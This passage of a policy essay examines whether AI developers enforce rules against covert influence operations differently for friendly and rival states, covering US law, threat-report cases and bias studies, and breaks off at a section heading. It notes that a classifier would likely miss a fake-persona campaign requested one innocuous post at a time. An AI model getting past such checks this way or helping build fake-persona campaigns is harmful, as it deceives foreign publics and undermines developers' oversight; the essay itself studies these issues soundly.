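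The law on covert action, 50 U.S.C. § 3093, applies to operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each one in a written finding and inform Congress. The law also forbids covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion, policies or the media in the United States. But it does not apply to "traditional military activities", so whether it covers a military operation depends on what the military may count as traditional.

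In Section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year, Congress affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct clandestine operations in the "information environment", which includes social media, and classed them as traditional military activities. The defence secretary can therefore authorise a secret online campaign abroad without a presidential finding, provided that it serves one of the military purposes listed in the section, which include influence in places where no fighting is taking place.

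International law may restrict such campaigns too. States may not coerce each other in matters such as the choice of a government or a health policy, but lawyers disagree about whether spreading lies is coercive. A Pentagon lawyer who thinks it isn't would probably conclude that such a campaign is lawful, and a developer that has agreed to "any lawful use" would then have little contractual basis to object.

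The military has shown interest in using AI for this work. The Intercept reported in October 2024 that US Special Operations Command, which includes the army's main psychological operations units, wanted technology to create convincing online personas with realistic images and video. In August 2025 The Intercept described another document, in which the command sought AI agents to help influence foreign audiences on a large scale. These were requests to industry and don't show what the command has bought or used, but they suggest that a ban on fake personas would interfere with something the military wants to do.

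### The Philippines campaign, rerun with a chatbot

In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had secretly run a campaign against Chinese Covid-19 vaccines in the Philippines from 2020 into 2021. It used fake social media accounts that posed as Filipinos and cast doubt on the vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac, and on Chinese masks and test kits. The military later extended the campaign to Muslim audiences in other regions, with posts suggesting that Chinese vaccines contained pork products and were therefore forbidden.

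The target audience matters because the Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States. One friendly state deceived the people of another to hurt a rival, so a rule that distinguished only between friendly and hostile governments could not settle the case.

The military ran the campaign before ChatGPT existed. If it repeated the campaign today, it could use a chatbot to write the posts in Tagalog, give each account a consistent personality and answer replies. The table shows how that use would be treated under Anthropic's current public policy, the same policy with the June 2024 exception, and a bare "any lawful use" contract.

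| Part of the campaign | Public policy | With the June 2024 exception | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting as invented Filipinos | Barred, as fake personas | Barred | Probably allowed |
| Concealing that the US military is paying | Barred, as hidden sponsorship | Barred | Probably allowed |
| Claiming falsely that the vaccine contains pork | Barred, as false health information | Barred | Probably allowed |
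| Spreading one message through many linked accounts | Barred, as a network that hides a common source | Barred | Probably allowed |
| Writing software to run the accounts | Barred, as a tool for deceptive campaigns | Barred | Probably allowed |
| Analysing what Filipinos fear about vaccines | Depends on the purpose | Allowed for intelligence, but not to support the campaign | Allowed |
| Publishing accurate trial results under the embassy's name | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

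Anthropic's public policy bars the campaign on several grounds, and would still bar it if the posts had been accurate. Early trials found Sinovac's vaccine less effective at preventing illness than some Western ones, and the military could have built a campaign on that fact alone. The posts would still have used fake identities and concealed their sponsor.

The other public policies also prohibit the campaign, but less clearly. OpenAI's ban on deceit and Meta's ban on intentionally misleading others both cover the fake Filipino personas. SpaceXSI bans the fake accounts. Google's policy covers the campaign as a deceptive action, but its more specific clauses fit poorly. Its ban on impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" does not cover invented people, and it is debatable whether its ban on misleading claims about "harmful health practices" covers a lie that discourages vaccination.

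Analysis is the difficult part of the June 2024 exception. An intelligence agency may use Claude to study Filipinos' attitudes to vaccines, perhaps to learn whether China's popularity is rising. A psychological operations unit could use the resulting summary to choose which fears to exploit. Anthropic's terms would forbid passing it on for that purpose, but the request to Claude would look the same in both cases, and Anthropic cannot see requests on a classified network.

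The court does not list every ban in the Pentagon's terms of January 2026, so it is unknown whether they would have allowed the rest of the campaign. The terms discussed that winter would probably have allowed it, if Anthropic did give up every restriction except those on spying on Americans and autonomous warfare. The campaign spied on no Americans, and although people who refused a vaccine may have died, that was not autonomous warfare.

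A contract for "any lawful use" would probably permit the whole campaign. It served a military purpose abroad and targeted foreigners, so the ban on domestic propaganda would not apply, and section 1631 would probably exempt it from needing a presidential finding. Some uncertainty remains about international law and about posts that Filipinos in the United States would also read. Under the propaganda ban, the military's lawyers would have to consider whether reaching those readers was incidental or part of the plan.

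The published part of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon does not forbid the campaign either, though an unpublished clause could. The terms OpenAI quotes contain nothing on deception, and the campaign would not cross any of the three red lines OpenAI announced with the agreement.

OpenAI might still block the campaign by technical means. It says the safeguards it runs under the agreement cover its red lines "and others", which could include deception. A classifier would have a good chance of detecting a request for two hundred fake Filipino personas hostile to Sinovac. It would be much less likely to detect the campaign if the unit asked for one short post at a time in the voice of a worried mother in Manila, because a novelist or an advertising agency might ask for the same thing.

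## What enforcement records show about friendly states

The published rules against deception apply to all states. If developers treat friendly states more leniently, the difference must lie in private contracts or in enforcement. The main public evidence on enforcement comes from threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they found and stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic have used these reports to announce bans on operators from Israel, the United Arab Emirates and several US treaty allies. They have announced far more bans on operators from China, Russia and Iran, but that imbalance alone doesn't prove that they are more lenient toward friendly states.

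### How a threat report is made

A developer can only act on an operation it notices, perhaps because its classifiers flag a batch of prompts or an outsider sends a tip. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) lists eight cases under the heading of covert influence. OpenAI found four of them through its own investigations, and the other four began with outside work: a Meta report, a Microsoft report, research at Clemson University, and public reporting on a viral hoax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists nine influence cases, of which seven came from the company's own investigations, one from a tip by the research project All Eyes on Wagner, and one from a tip by OpenAI. The operations that developers catch therefore depend partly on which ones outsiders choose to investigate.

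The developer then tries to work out who is behind the accounts. Operators often reveal who they are. Three Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude but named their institutions in conversation and asked for documents with official branding. Anthropic states its confidence in some of its conclusions. For example, it had low confidence that the person recruiting informants against Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. An operator who never mentions an employer or a client may appear in the report only as a private company.

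Anthropic and OpenAI publish only some of their enforcement cases, and neither lists the ones it leaves out. Anthropic picks the "most notable and novel" activity and warns that it isn't typical. OpenAI called its October 2024 cases a sample. By then it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year.

In its published report, the developer usually names the operation, describes how it used the model, and rates its reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one community on one platform) to 6. The developer may also list websites and accounts so that other companies can act. It nearly always penalizes the operation by banning its accounts.

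### The cases by country

The table counts each case study once, under the country where the developer places the operator. An operation that came back and got a second case study counts twice. The OpenAI column covers the influence cases in its reports of May 2024, October 2024 and June 2025, including a hoax and a gambling spam network that OpenAI put under the same heading.

| Operator's country | Anthropic, influence | Anthropic, surveillance | OpenAI, influence | Total |
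|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Iran | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Russia | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Israel (one firm is Israeli-Singaporean) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turkey | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Philippines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bangladesh, Kenya, Mali, Rwanda (one each) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
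| No country named | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 19 | 38 |

China, Iran and Russia account for 22 of the 38 cases. The United States, its treaty allies, Israel and the United Arab Emirates account for eight, or nine counting Kenya, which has a looser security partnership with the United States.

An operator's country is not necessarily its sponsor. Anthropic ties 11 of its 19 cases to a government, state body or state media: four Chinese, three Iranian, two Russian, one Emirati and one Malian. It names no state sponsor for the other eight. Of the 11, only the Emirati case involves a friendly government, and none involves the United States or a treaty ally.

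OpenAI is more reluctant to accuse any government. Its *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) linked one Russian network only to "individuals from Russia". For the Chinese network Spamouflage, it cited Meta and the FBI, which had connected the network's activity to Chinese law enforcement.

OpenAI's other reports have added mostly Chinese and Russian cases. In February 2025 it banned accounts that were writing marketing material for a social media monitoring tool. The tool's creators claimed it had sent reports of protests to the Chinese security services, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). That October OpenAI reported a Chinese operation that posted about the Philippine president and the return of a Russian network described in its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists four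 covert influence cases, one of which is identified as Chinese in its title. Glavnoe's *OpenAI banned a set of accounts that generated Russian propaganda content* links another to the Russian media network Rybar.

ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI described another likely Chinese operation in June 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported on Russian accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

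### STOIC

The best-known case from a friendly country, and one of the earliest, came in May 2024, when OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts run by STOIC, a political campaign management firm in Israel. The firm used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and four websites that posed as activist groups. It also used them to invent people of a given age, gender and location, with biographies. Some of these fake people replied to posts by other fake people so that the posts seemed to have an audience.

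Most of the content was about the war in Gaza. OpenAI found posts that accused pro-Palestinian protesters at US universities of promoting terrorism and posts that portrayed Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life. Earlier research by others had found that the operation attacked the UN relief agency for Palestinians and warned Canadians about "radical Islamists". In Hebrew, the operation praised Israel's main trade union organisation. When STOIC asked for personal information on Israelis who had commented on the union, the models refused. In May the firm turned to the Indian election and criticised the ruling party, and OpenAI stopped some of this activity within a day.

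Hardly anyone outside the network engaged with the posts, and OpenAI rated the operation 2 on the Breakout Scale. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reported that Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts linked to the same company, STOIC. Meta also sent STOIC a cease and desist letter, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

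OpenAI named the firm, STOIC, but not a client. A week later, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a STOIC campaign aimed at US lawmakers and allocated about $2 million to it. The ministry denied involvement. If the newspaper was right, a case that looks commercial in OpenAI's report was partly the work of a friendly government. OpenAI may not have known this, since a contractor has no reason to name its client when using a chatbot.

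### The other cases from friendly countries

In October 2024, OpenAI reported on a "US-origin" network it called A2Z. The network ran at least 150 accounts on X and Facebook, wrote in about a dozen languages, and mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan, sometimes in reply to criticism of its human rights record. A smaller group of accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a stable place to invest. OpenAI suspected that the operation was commercial but did not name a company or client. After OpenAI banned the network, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting for many weeks. The second American case was a hoax in which someone, probably in the United States, posed on X as a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credits had run out.

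OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes how Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to write thousands of short comments praising President Marcos or mocking his vice president. In its sales pitches, the company said it had created five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda. OpenAI banned the company's ChatGPT accounts and believes it tried several times to return. OpenAI did not say who the client was.

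Another case, not listed in the table, also involves the Emirates. Before Ghana's 2024 election, a company with offices in the Emirates and Ghana used ChatGPT to support the vice president's candidacy, according to OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025).

Anthropic's largest commercial case involved a French advertising agency, LKM Company, which ran about 70 fake local news sites and had Claude rewrite real stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites often sided with the Democratic Republic of Congo's government in its conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

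In the Turkish case, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul, used Claude to build an election platform for Malaysia that profiled voters in all 222 constituencies and managed about a thousand fake X accounts. Its operators asked for a million artificial views in support of Malaysia's prime minister and produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician. They also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

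Anthropic's surveillance cases include one with an Israeli connection. In June 2026 it banned an account being used to build a system that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, population group and political leaning. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The system, which was at the pilot stage when Anthropic caught it, produced Arabic briefings in the style of a government report, probably for customers in the Gulf.

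The most serious case involving a friendly state is that of the United Arab Emirates, because Anthropic attributes it to the government. One person used Claude to run a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and against critics of the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The campaign had about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front group that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation. The same person compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN human rights experts, and wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council on the condition that neither would mention the Emirates.

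Anthropic linked the campaign to Emirati officials "with high confidence", partly because an instruction file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. How much the campaign achieved is less clear. Anthropic lists the UN testimony as delivered in a live session in its overview, but writes in its case study that it can't confirm that any testimony reached its audience.

### Wording and sanctions

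OpenAI used much the same language for STOIC as for the four Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations in the same report. It called each a "threat actor", described their accounts, content and impact under the same headings, and published STOIC's four web domains. It called the Israeli firm "for-hire" and three of the others "persistent", a fair description of networks that researchers had followed for years.

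OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) is a little more careful about STOIC, the Israeli firm, than about the other actors. It calls the Russian, Chinese and Iranian cases operations or networks, but describes STOIC's as "activity by a commercial company" and adds that "technically we disrupted the activity, not the company". The caveat is true, but OpenAI did not disrupt the Iranian organisation behind one of the other cases either, and it added no such caveat there.

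OpenAI's June 2025 report has a similar difference in wording. Its summary refers to "comment spamming apparently from the Philippines" but to "covert influence attempts" potentially linked with Russia and Iran. The case study itself labels the Philippine activity covert influence, and the method of the company behind it closely resembled that of a Chinese network in the same report, which also filled TikTok comment sections with fake reactions. The differences in the two summaries are small. Anthropic's heading for the Emirati case, by contrast, calls it a "UAE-directed influence operation", which is as blunt as anything it writes about Russia.

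The penalties were nearly identical. Both developers banned the accounts they had found and, in most cases, shared technical details with other companies. Anthropic had an additional reason to ban 16 accounts linked to Iranian security agencies, because it does not sell Claude in Iran. It also gave government authorities information about an Iranian operator who was tracking US warships, but it mentions sharing details of the Emirati campaign only with other companies. The threat to sailors is enough to explain that difference.

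Developers treated states unequally mainly through access rules that predated these investigations. Chinese, Russian and Iranian operators were already barred as customers, so a ban only enforced their exclusion. When an Emirati or French operator loses an account, other customers in the country keep theirs. Anthropic announced no restriction on the Emirates as a whole, just as Microsoft withdrew services from one Israeli unit without cutting off the whole country.

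### Two outside comparisons

Researchers have documented covert operations by friendly states that no AI developer's report describes. In August 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice*, a study of accounts that Twitter and Meta had just removed. In a series of separate campaigns over about five years, the accounts had promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. They used computer-generated faces, posed as independent news outlets and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Few of their posts attracted more than a handful of likes.

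Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the accounts' presumed countries of origin, and Meta listed the United States. That November, Meta linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military. The case shows that a friendly state has used the same methods as its rivals, and that US companies will expose it at least sometimes. It also shows how long such an operation can last on platforms that look for fake accounts.

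The Intercept reported in December 2022, based on internal emails, that Twitter had put a group of US military accounts on a protected list in 2017 at the military's request, and that some of them later concealed their connection to it. This is direct evidence of leniency that nobody could have found by counting published takedowns.

The second comparison involves AI. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a report on a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The operators had created the accounts in 2023 but hardly used them until January 2025. Some of the activity, including an AI-generated video of the strike on Tehran's Evin prison, coincided with Israel's attacks on Iran that June. Citizen Lab compared several explanations and concluded that an Israeli government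 agency, or a contractor working closely under one, was most likely responsible.

None of the cases in the table matches this network. The lack of a match would reflect badly on OpenAI or Anthropic if the operators had used their models, but Citizen Lab did not establish that they did. Claude does not generate video, and many other companies' tools do. Anthropic has also acted against a campaign with a similar target, even though that campaign opposed a US rival. In 2026 it banned people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, who had used Claude to impersonate a real activist and hold political conversations with his contacts inside Iran.

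### What a small number of cases can prove

The imbalance in the reports does not reliably show leniency toward friendly states, because developers may detect a smaller share of those states' operations. For example, suppose rival states run 100 operations on a developer's models and friendly states run 20. The developer catches half of the rival operations but only a tenth of the friendly ones, and it publishes every case it catches. Its reports would show 50 rival cases and 2 friendly ones, a ratio of 25 to 1, although the true ratio is 5 to 1.

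The reported ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates. Here that is 5 × (0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 25. A reader who knows only the reported ratio can't work out the other two numbers. The table shows quite different situations that could produce the same 50 and 2 cases. In each row, the developer catches and publishes 50 of 100 rival operations.

| Situation | Friendly operations | Caught | Published |
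|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly operations are harder to catch | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Friendly states run fewer operations | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The developer hides most of what it catches | 20 | 10 | 2 |

Only the last row clearly shows leniency. In the first row, the developer may catch few friendly operations because it prefers not to look for them, which would also be leniency, or because friendly operators hide better even when it looks equally hard.

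The real figures have the same problem. The 22 rival and 8 friendly cases give a ratio of just under 3 to 1, which would be roughly the true ratio if the developers were equally good at catching both. If they were only a fifth as likely to catch a friendly operation as a rival one, there would be almost twice as many friendly operations as rival ones.

With so few cases, chance also matters. Suppose friendly governments ran three operations on Claude each year, and Anthropic had an even chance of catching each one. It would catch none in one year out of eight, even if it favoured no one. The single Emirati case likewise can't show that Anthropic treats all friendly governments as strictly as it treated the Emirates.

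### Explanations other than leniency

Friendly states may simply run fewer covert operations on commercial chatbots. China, Russia and Iran have large, long-running influence programmes, and the Chinese surveillance cases in Anthropic's report look like routine office work, with templates, daily briefings and a manual for colleagues. The accounts removed in 2022 show that the US military ran such campaigns too, but they don't show that it ran as many as those countries did.

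Operators in rival states are probably also easier to notice, because they have to disguise their location to use ChatGPT or Claude, and the disguise can attract attention. An advertising agency in France doesn't have to do this. In one of the Russian cases in OpenAI's May 2024 report, the operators connected through a service that helped people in Russia get around OpenAI's country restrictions.

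Tips from US agencies could widen the gap between recorded cases from rival and friendly states, because these agencies study foreign adversaries and have no reason to report their own government's operations. OpenAI's 2024 reports and Anthropic's 2026 report don't credit a US agency's tip in any influence case, though a company might keep such a tip secret. The government's public work does help with attribution, as the FBI's did for Spamouflage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) also says the company wanted to support efforts by "U.S. and allied governments", among others, to prevent abuse by adversaries. If investigators spend most of their time on authoritarian states, they will find more cases there, even if they would ban a friendly operator just as quickly.

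Open models are a weaker explanation. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers won't appear in any developer's threat report. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account did not stop it. China, Russia and Iran can download models as easily as France or Israel can, so open models explain a gap between rival and friendly cases only if friendly states rely on them more. There is little public evidence that they do.

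The US government's separate access is the most important explanation for its absence from threat reports. Anthropic can't read what the Pentagon types into Claude on a classified network, so its investigators would probably never learn of a covert campaign there. The campaign might not even count as a violation, which is what threat reports cover, because a contract for "any lawful use" could permit the Pentagon to do what gets other customers banned. The absence of US government cases is therefore very weak evidence of how strictly OpenAI and Anthropic enforce their policies.

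## Whether treating friendly states differently is inconsistent

A developer is consistent if it treats two uses differently only when they differ in a way its stated rule makes relevant. Suppose the rule is "no fake personas". If the developer bans a Chinese agency for posing as local nurses but knowingly lets an American agency do the same, it is inconsistent, because the rule doesn't mention the agency's country. If the rule were "no fake personas, except for agencies of the United States and its treaty allies", the same two decisions would be consistent.

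Consistency is therefore a weaker requirement than fairness. A developer that states an unjust rule and follows it is still consistent. Even perfect consistency would not settle whether a rule that favours friendly states is justified.

### Four places where consistency can fail

A developer is inconsistent if it publishes a reason and then ignores it. The deception clauses at the five largest US developers are consistent by this standard, because none of them mentions the sponsor's country. OpenAI's offer of "democratic" AI to other countries is less consistent, because its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

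Contracts are harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't publish its assessments of countries' safeguards. For example, a French and an Emirati intelligence service with similar powers under their own laws might ask for the same exception. Anthropic could refuse only the Emirati service without being inconsistent if it judged the UAE's safeguards inadequate.

Enforcement fails if a developer knows of two similar violations and acts on only one. Published threat reports can't rule this out.

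The model's own answers are the easiest to test, because a researcher can change only the country in a prompt. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others, then swapped the countries of the user and the target. The models helped foreigners take power from Americans more readily than they helped Americans take power from foreigners. They showed no such bias on control requests, which didn't shift anyone's power. The effect was small. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points when the researchers set the United States and its allies against China and its allies. Chinese and American models leaned in the same direction.

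Other experiments found a bias in favour of Western states. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, and varied only which power supported them. GPT-5's scores averaged 80.5 out of 100 with American support, 66.6 with Chinese support and 63.2 with Russian support. Gemini's average fell from 85.0 with American support to 36.2 with Russian support. DeepSeek's scores barely differed until the prompt asked it to justify them, and then it also scored the policies lower with Chinese or Russian support. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that models judged American and British positions valid more often than Soviet or Chinese ones.

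These results are compatible, because a model can rate the US government as more credible and still hesitate to help an American take power from someone else. None of the three studies tested requests to deceive the public on a state's behalf, so they show only that a country's name can change an answer. Chupilkin accepts that trust between states can matter to whether a policy works, but objects that the models apply this judgment without being asked and without disclosing how much weight they give it. If a model judged requests for fake personas in this way, it would be applying a distinction its developer never wrote down.

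Developers' own tests mostly don't measure whether friendly states get different treatment. In Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. The model therefore showed no favouritism on those prompts, but an intelligence agency's requests might be quite different.

### The argument for different treatment

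Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the fullest case by a developer for favouring democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he supports using AI for national defence except in ways that would make democracies "more like our autocratic adversaries". He wants democracies' intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He calls domestic mass propaganda entirely illegitimate but sets no equally clear limit on deceiving foreigners. He does suggest that mass propaganda with powerful AI could sometimes be a crime against humanity.

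The case for treating friendly states differently when they seek help with deception has three premises: democratic governments act under law and oversight, their aims are more often defensive, and refusing them leaves their rivals with an advantage.

Oversight matters because courts, legislators and journalists can stop or punish an agency that goes too far. According to *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions*, an agency under such oversight may sometimes have a duty to lie and manipulate. But this oversight mainly protects a government's own citizens. A Kenyan whom an American agency deceives, for example, can't vote against the US president. Amodei himself describes the safeguards as preventing the security services from being "turned inwards against their own population".

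A supporter could reply that oversight at home prevents some abuses abroad. In *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations*, Skerker (2023) considers deception illegitimate if it serves only a leader's re-election or enrichment, and a free press is more likely to expose such deception than a state broadcaster. This is an advantage, but it does not protect the victims of a deception that the overseers approve.

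The claim about defensive aims has a longer history. William Colby, a former CIA director, argued in *Public Policy Secret Action* (1989) that covert action must meet tests of self-defence and proportionality. Beitz (1989), in *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, replied that Colby's idea of self-defence was "extremely elastic". The history of the Cold War supports Beitz's objection. *Covert Action Can Be Just* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 1993) concedes that the communist threat was so compelling that most covert operations needed no more specific justification. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 interventions in foreign elections by the two superpowers between 1946 and 2000, 81 of them by the United States. Sanyal (2010), in *US Military and Covert Action and Global Justice*, calls American intervention and covert action a significant contributor to global injustice.

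However, the number of interventions doesn't reveal their aims. In *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (2018), the philosopher Cécile Fabre discusses the foreign help that Serbia's opposition received in 2000 against Slobodan Milošević, whom an international tribunal had indicted for crimes against humanity. Many people believe the opposition would have lost without American assistance. Helping it was a much better cause than keeping a dictator in power. But if the cause justifies the operation, a developer should ask about the cause instead of inferring it from the sponsor's form of government. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a similar objection to Amodei, arguing that "authoritarian" describes how a state is run internally, whereas the danger to others depends on whether it is aggressive.

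The remaining premise is that rivals will use their own models to deceive people whatever American developers do. Amodei argues that, at some level, democracies can answer autocratic threats only by matching and outclassing them militarily. His argument is more convincing for drones than for fake nurses, because an American fake persona does not cancel out a Chinese one. Kastner, in *It's dictators, not democracies, that are vulnerable to subversion*, argues that democracies are less susceptible than people fear. If so, it is less risky for them not to copy their rivals. A supporter of covert action could reply that subversion should then work better when used against dictatorships than when used by them.

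The premise is strongest in war. In 1943 British intelligence put false invasion plans on a corpse and let it wash up in Spain, and the Germans reinforced Greece instead of Sicily. An army that refused to deceive its enemy would lose lives for very little moral gain.

### The argument against different treatment

The opposing argument also has three premises: deception harms its victims whoever is behind it, covert operations escape the oversight that was supposed to justify them, and a friendly government can change.

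Skerker explains the harm by comparing deception with robbery. People know when they are being robbed, but people who believe a lie serve the deceiver's interests while thinking they are pursuing their own. This is true of a voter who believes a forged story, whether Russia or the United States forged it. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) treats foreign actors as illegitimate participants in a country's democratic process because they are outside its political community, and an American agency is as much an outsider in Kenya as a Russian one. Cibralic (2024), in *Influence, War, and Ethics*, focuses less on whether the speaker is foreign than on hidden identities and false information, but that approach makes no exception for friendly states either.

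One objection is that some people have no right to the truth. Skerker argues that people forfeit the right to honest dealing by violating others' rights, and waive it by joining a practice such as war or espionage, where both sides expect deception. Fabre goes further, arguing that citizens who would vote for mass human rights violations forfeit their claim to a free and fair election. These are good reasons to make exceptions, but they depend on the target's conduct. Fabre's argument could justify even an autocracy in subverting an election to prevent atrocities.

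Voters can't oversee a campaign they don't know about. In 1976 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, reported a "basic tension—if not incompatibility" between covert operations and constitutional government. Defenders can answer that a government may keep a secret from the public while telling legislators. Skerker, drawing on the philosopher David Luban, adds that a government may use deception to hide an operation if it could publicly justify its reasons for doing so.

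But someone outside the agency has to apply that test. US law lets the defence secretary authorise some secret online campaigns without a presidential finding, and Tech Policy Press' *Pentagon psyop scandal demands an urgent debate on propaganda ethics* argues that the Pentagon can't be left to "check its own homework". A developer can't do the checking either if it can't see how its model is used on a classified network. So oversight is a good reason to trust the operations that legislators actually examine, but not a state's covert operations in general.

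Governments also change, and Amodei writes that safeguards are already "gradually eroding in some democracies". A developer can review and end its contracts, as any supplier can, but an agency may keep using a model it already has on a closed network, and withdrawing without a stated ground would revive the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers' vetoes. It would be better for the developer to state its grounds for withdrawal in advance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies whose members must reject AI-powered repression and maintain safeguards against it. A developer could set the same condition for its customers.

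### Three pairs of operations

In each of the following pairs, the United States and Russia run the same operation, with the same target, content and purpose, so that only the sponsor differs. Better aims therefore cannot justify treating the two operations differently, which leaves only oversight and the rival's advantage as possible justifications.

#### A fake news site before a foreign election

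Each state creates a fake local newspaper site and invents a bribery story about a candidate. Under Skerker's framework, both operations are wrong, because states must not subvert other countries' fair elections or truthful media. American oversight gives the voters no remedy before they vote, and a second fake newspaper would confuse them further. An essay summarised in R Street Institute's *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, And The Rule Of Prohibited Intervention* would also treat strategic covert deception as a breach of international law, whichever state was responsible.

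Fabre's exception might apply if the candidate planned atrocities, but it would then cover the Russian site too. Fabre also warns that disinformation can create enough distrust to undermine democracy. A developer should therefore refuse both states. The United States could still intervene openly. Intervening states have used explicit threats or promises in more than 30% of cases since the Cold War, according to an interview published by the Ralph Bunche Institute. Such pressure may be wrong for other reasons, but voters know where it comes from.

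#### False messages to an enemy unit

The Russian and American armies each send false signals that lead enemy artillery to fire on the enemy's own forces. Skerker considers this permissible because soldiers are legitimate targets of deception and civilians are unlikely to intercept military frequencies. He and some other philosophers also hold that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to fight. On that view, the Russian trick wrongs its targets no more than the American one does. Critics such as Jeff McMahan reject this equality and would ask which side is fighting a just war.

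However, a developer is also choosing which army to strengthen. An American company can help its own country's army and refuse Russia's because it wants the United States and its allies to win, without claiming that American deception is more honest than Russian deception. Different treatment is easiest to defend in this comparison.

#### An undisclosed campaign for vaccination

In the hardest pair to judge, each state runs accounts that pose as local nurses and post accurate information about an effective vaccine. This has a far better purpose than the US military's campaign in the Philippines, and people who believe the posts will probably be healthier.

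Skerker thinks it is normally wrong to deceive an innocent audience about a message's source, even for a good purpose. He makes an exception for LC-Cassock, a 1960s CIA operation that used near-exact copies of East German magazines to distribute accurate information the authorities wanted to conceal. East Germans could not easily have got an openly American magazine. Most governments don't block information about vaccines, so an embassy could usually publish it under its own name.

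The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin thinks it is wrong in itself for a foreign speaker to use a false identity, whereas Cibralic would decide case by case. Cibralic's approach is more likely to allow the fake nurses, but exposure could make people distrust real nurses, and that distrust might outlast the campaign. Whatever a developer decides, it has little reason to treat the sponsors differently, because an effective vaccine protects people equally well if Russia persuaded them to take it.

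### Differences a rule could name

Cibralic builds on a framework by the legal scholar Duncan Hollis, who compares influence operations by their transparency, deception, purpose, scale and effects. Whether the speaker is foreign doesn't matter in this framework. A developer could write several of these criteria into its rules and add others about the customer.

| Difference | What a rule could state | Effect |
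|---|---|---|
| Target | Customers may deceive enemy forces in an armed conflict, but not civilians | Allows the false signals; bars the news site and the fake nurses |
| Disclosure | States may campaign under their own names | Allows an open vaccination campaign |
| Censorship | States may hide who wrote accurate information if a government blocks it | Allows operations like LC-Cassock, but few vaccination campaigns |
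| Outside review | A legislative committee must know about the operation | Favours states with working oversight |
| Safeguards at home | An exception ends if the government dismantles its own legal limits | Gives the developer a stated reason to withdraw |
| Alliance | Only the armed forces of listed states may get military exceptions | Allows the American signals and refuses the Russian ones |

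Purpose is left out because nearly every government calls its operations defensive, and a developer can rarely check. A ban on helping with atrocities would be workable, but a general permission for "defensive" deception would be as easy to stretch as Colby's test.

Only the last row names the sponsor. A developer that published the list and applied the same terms to everyone on it would be consistent, even though it would openly put Russia's army at a disadvantage. Combined with the rule about targets, this approach would also limit the favouritism to war, where the case for it is strongest.

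A published rule that let listed allies deceive foreign civilians would also be consistent. But those civilians could read it, and the developer would have to explain to its customers in their countries why it had agreed to help deceive them.

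## How consistency could be audited

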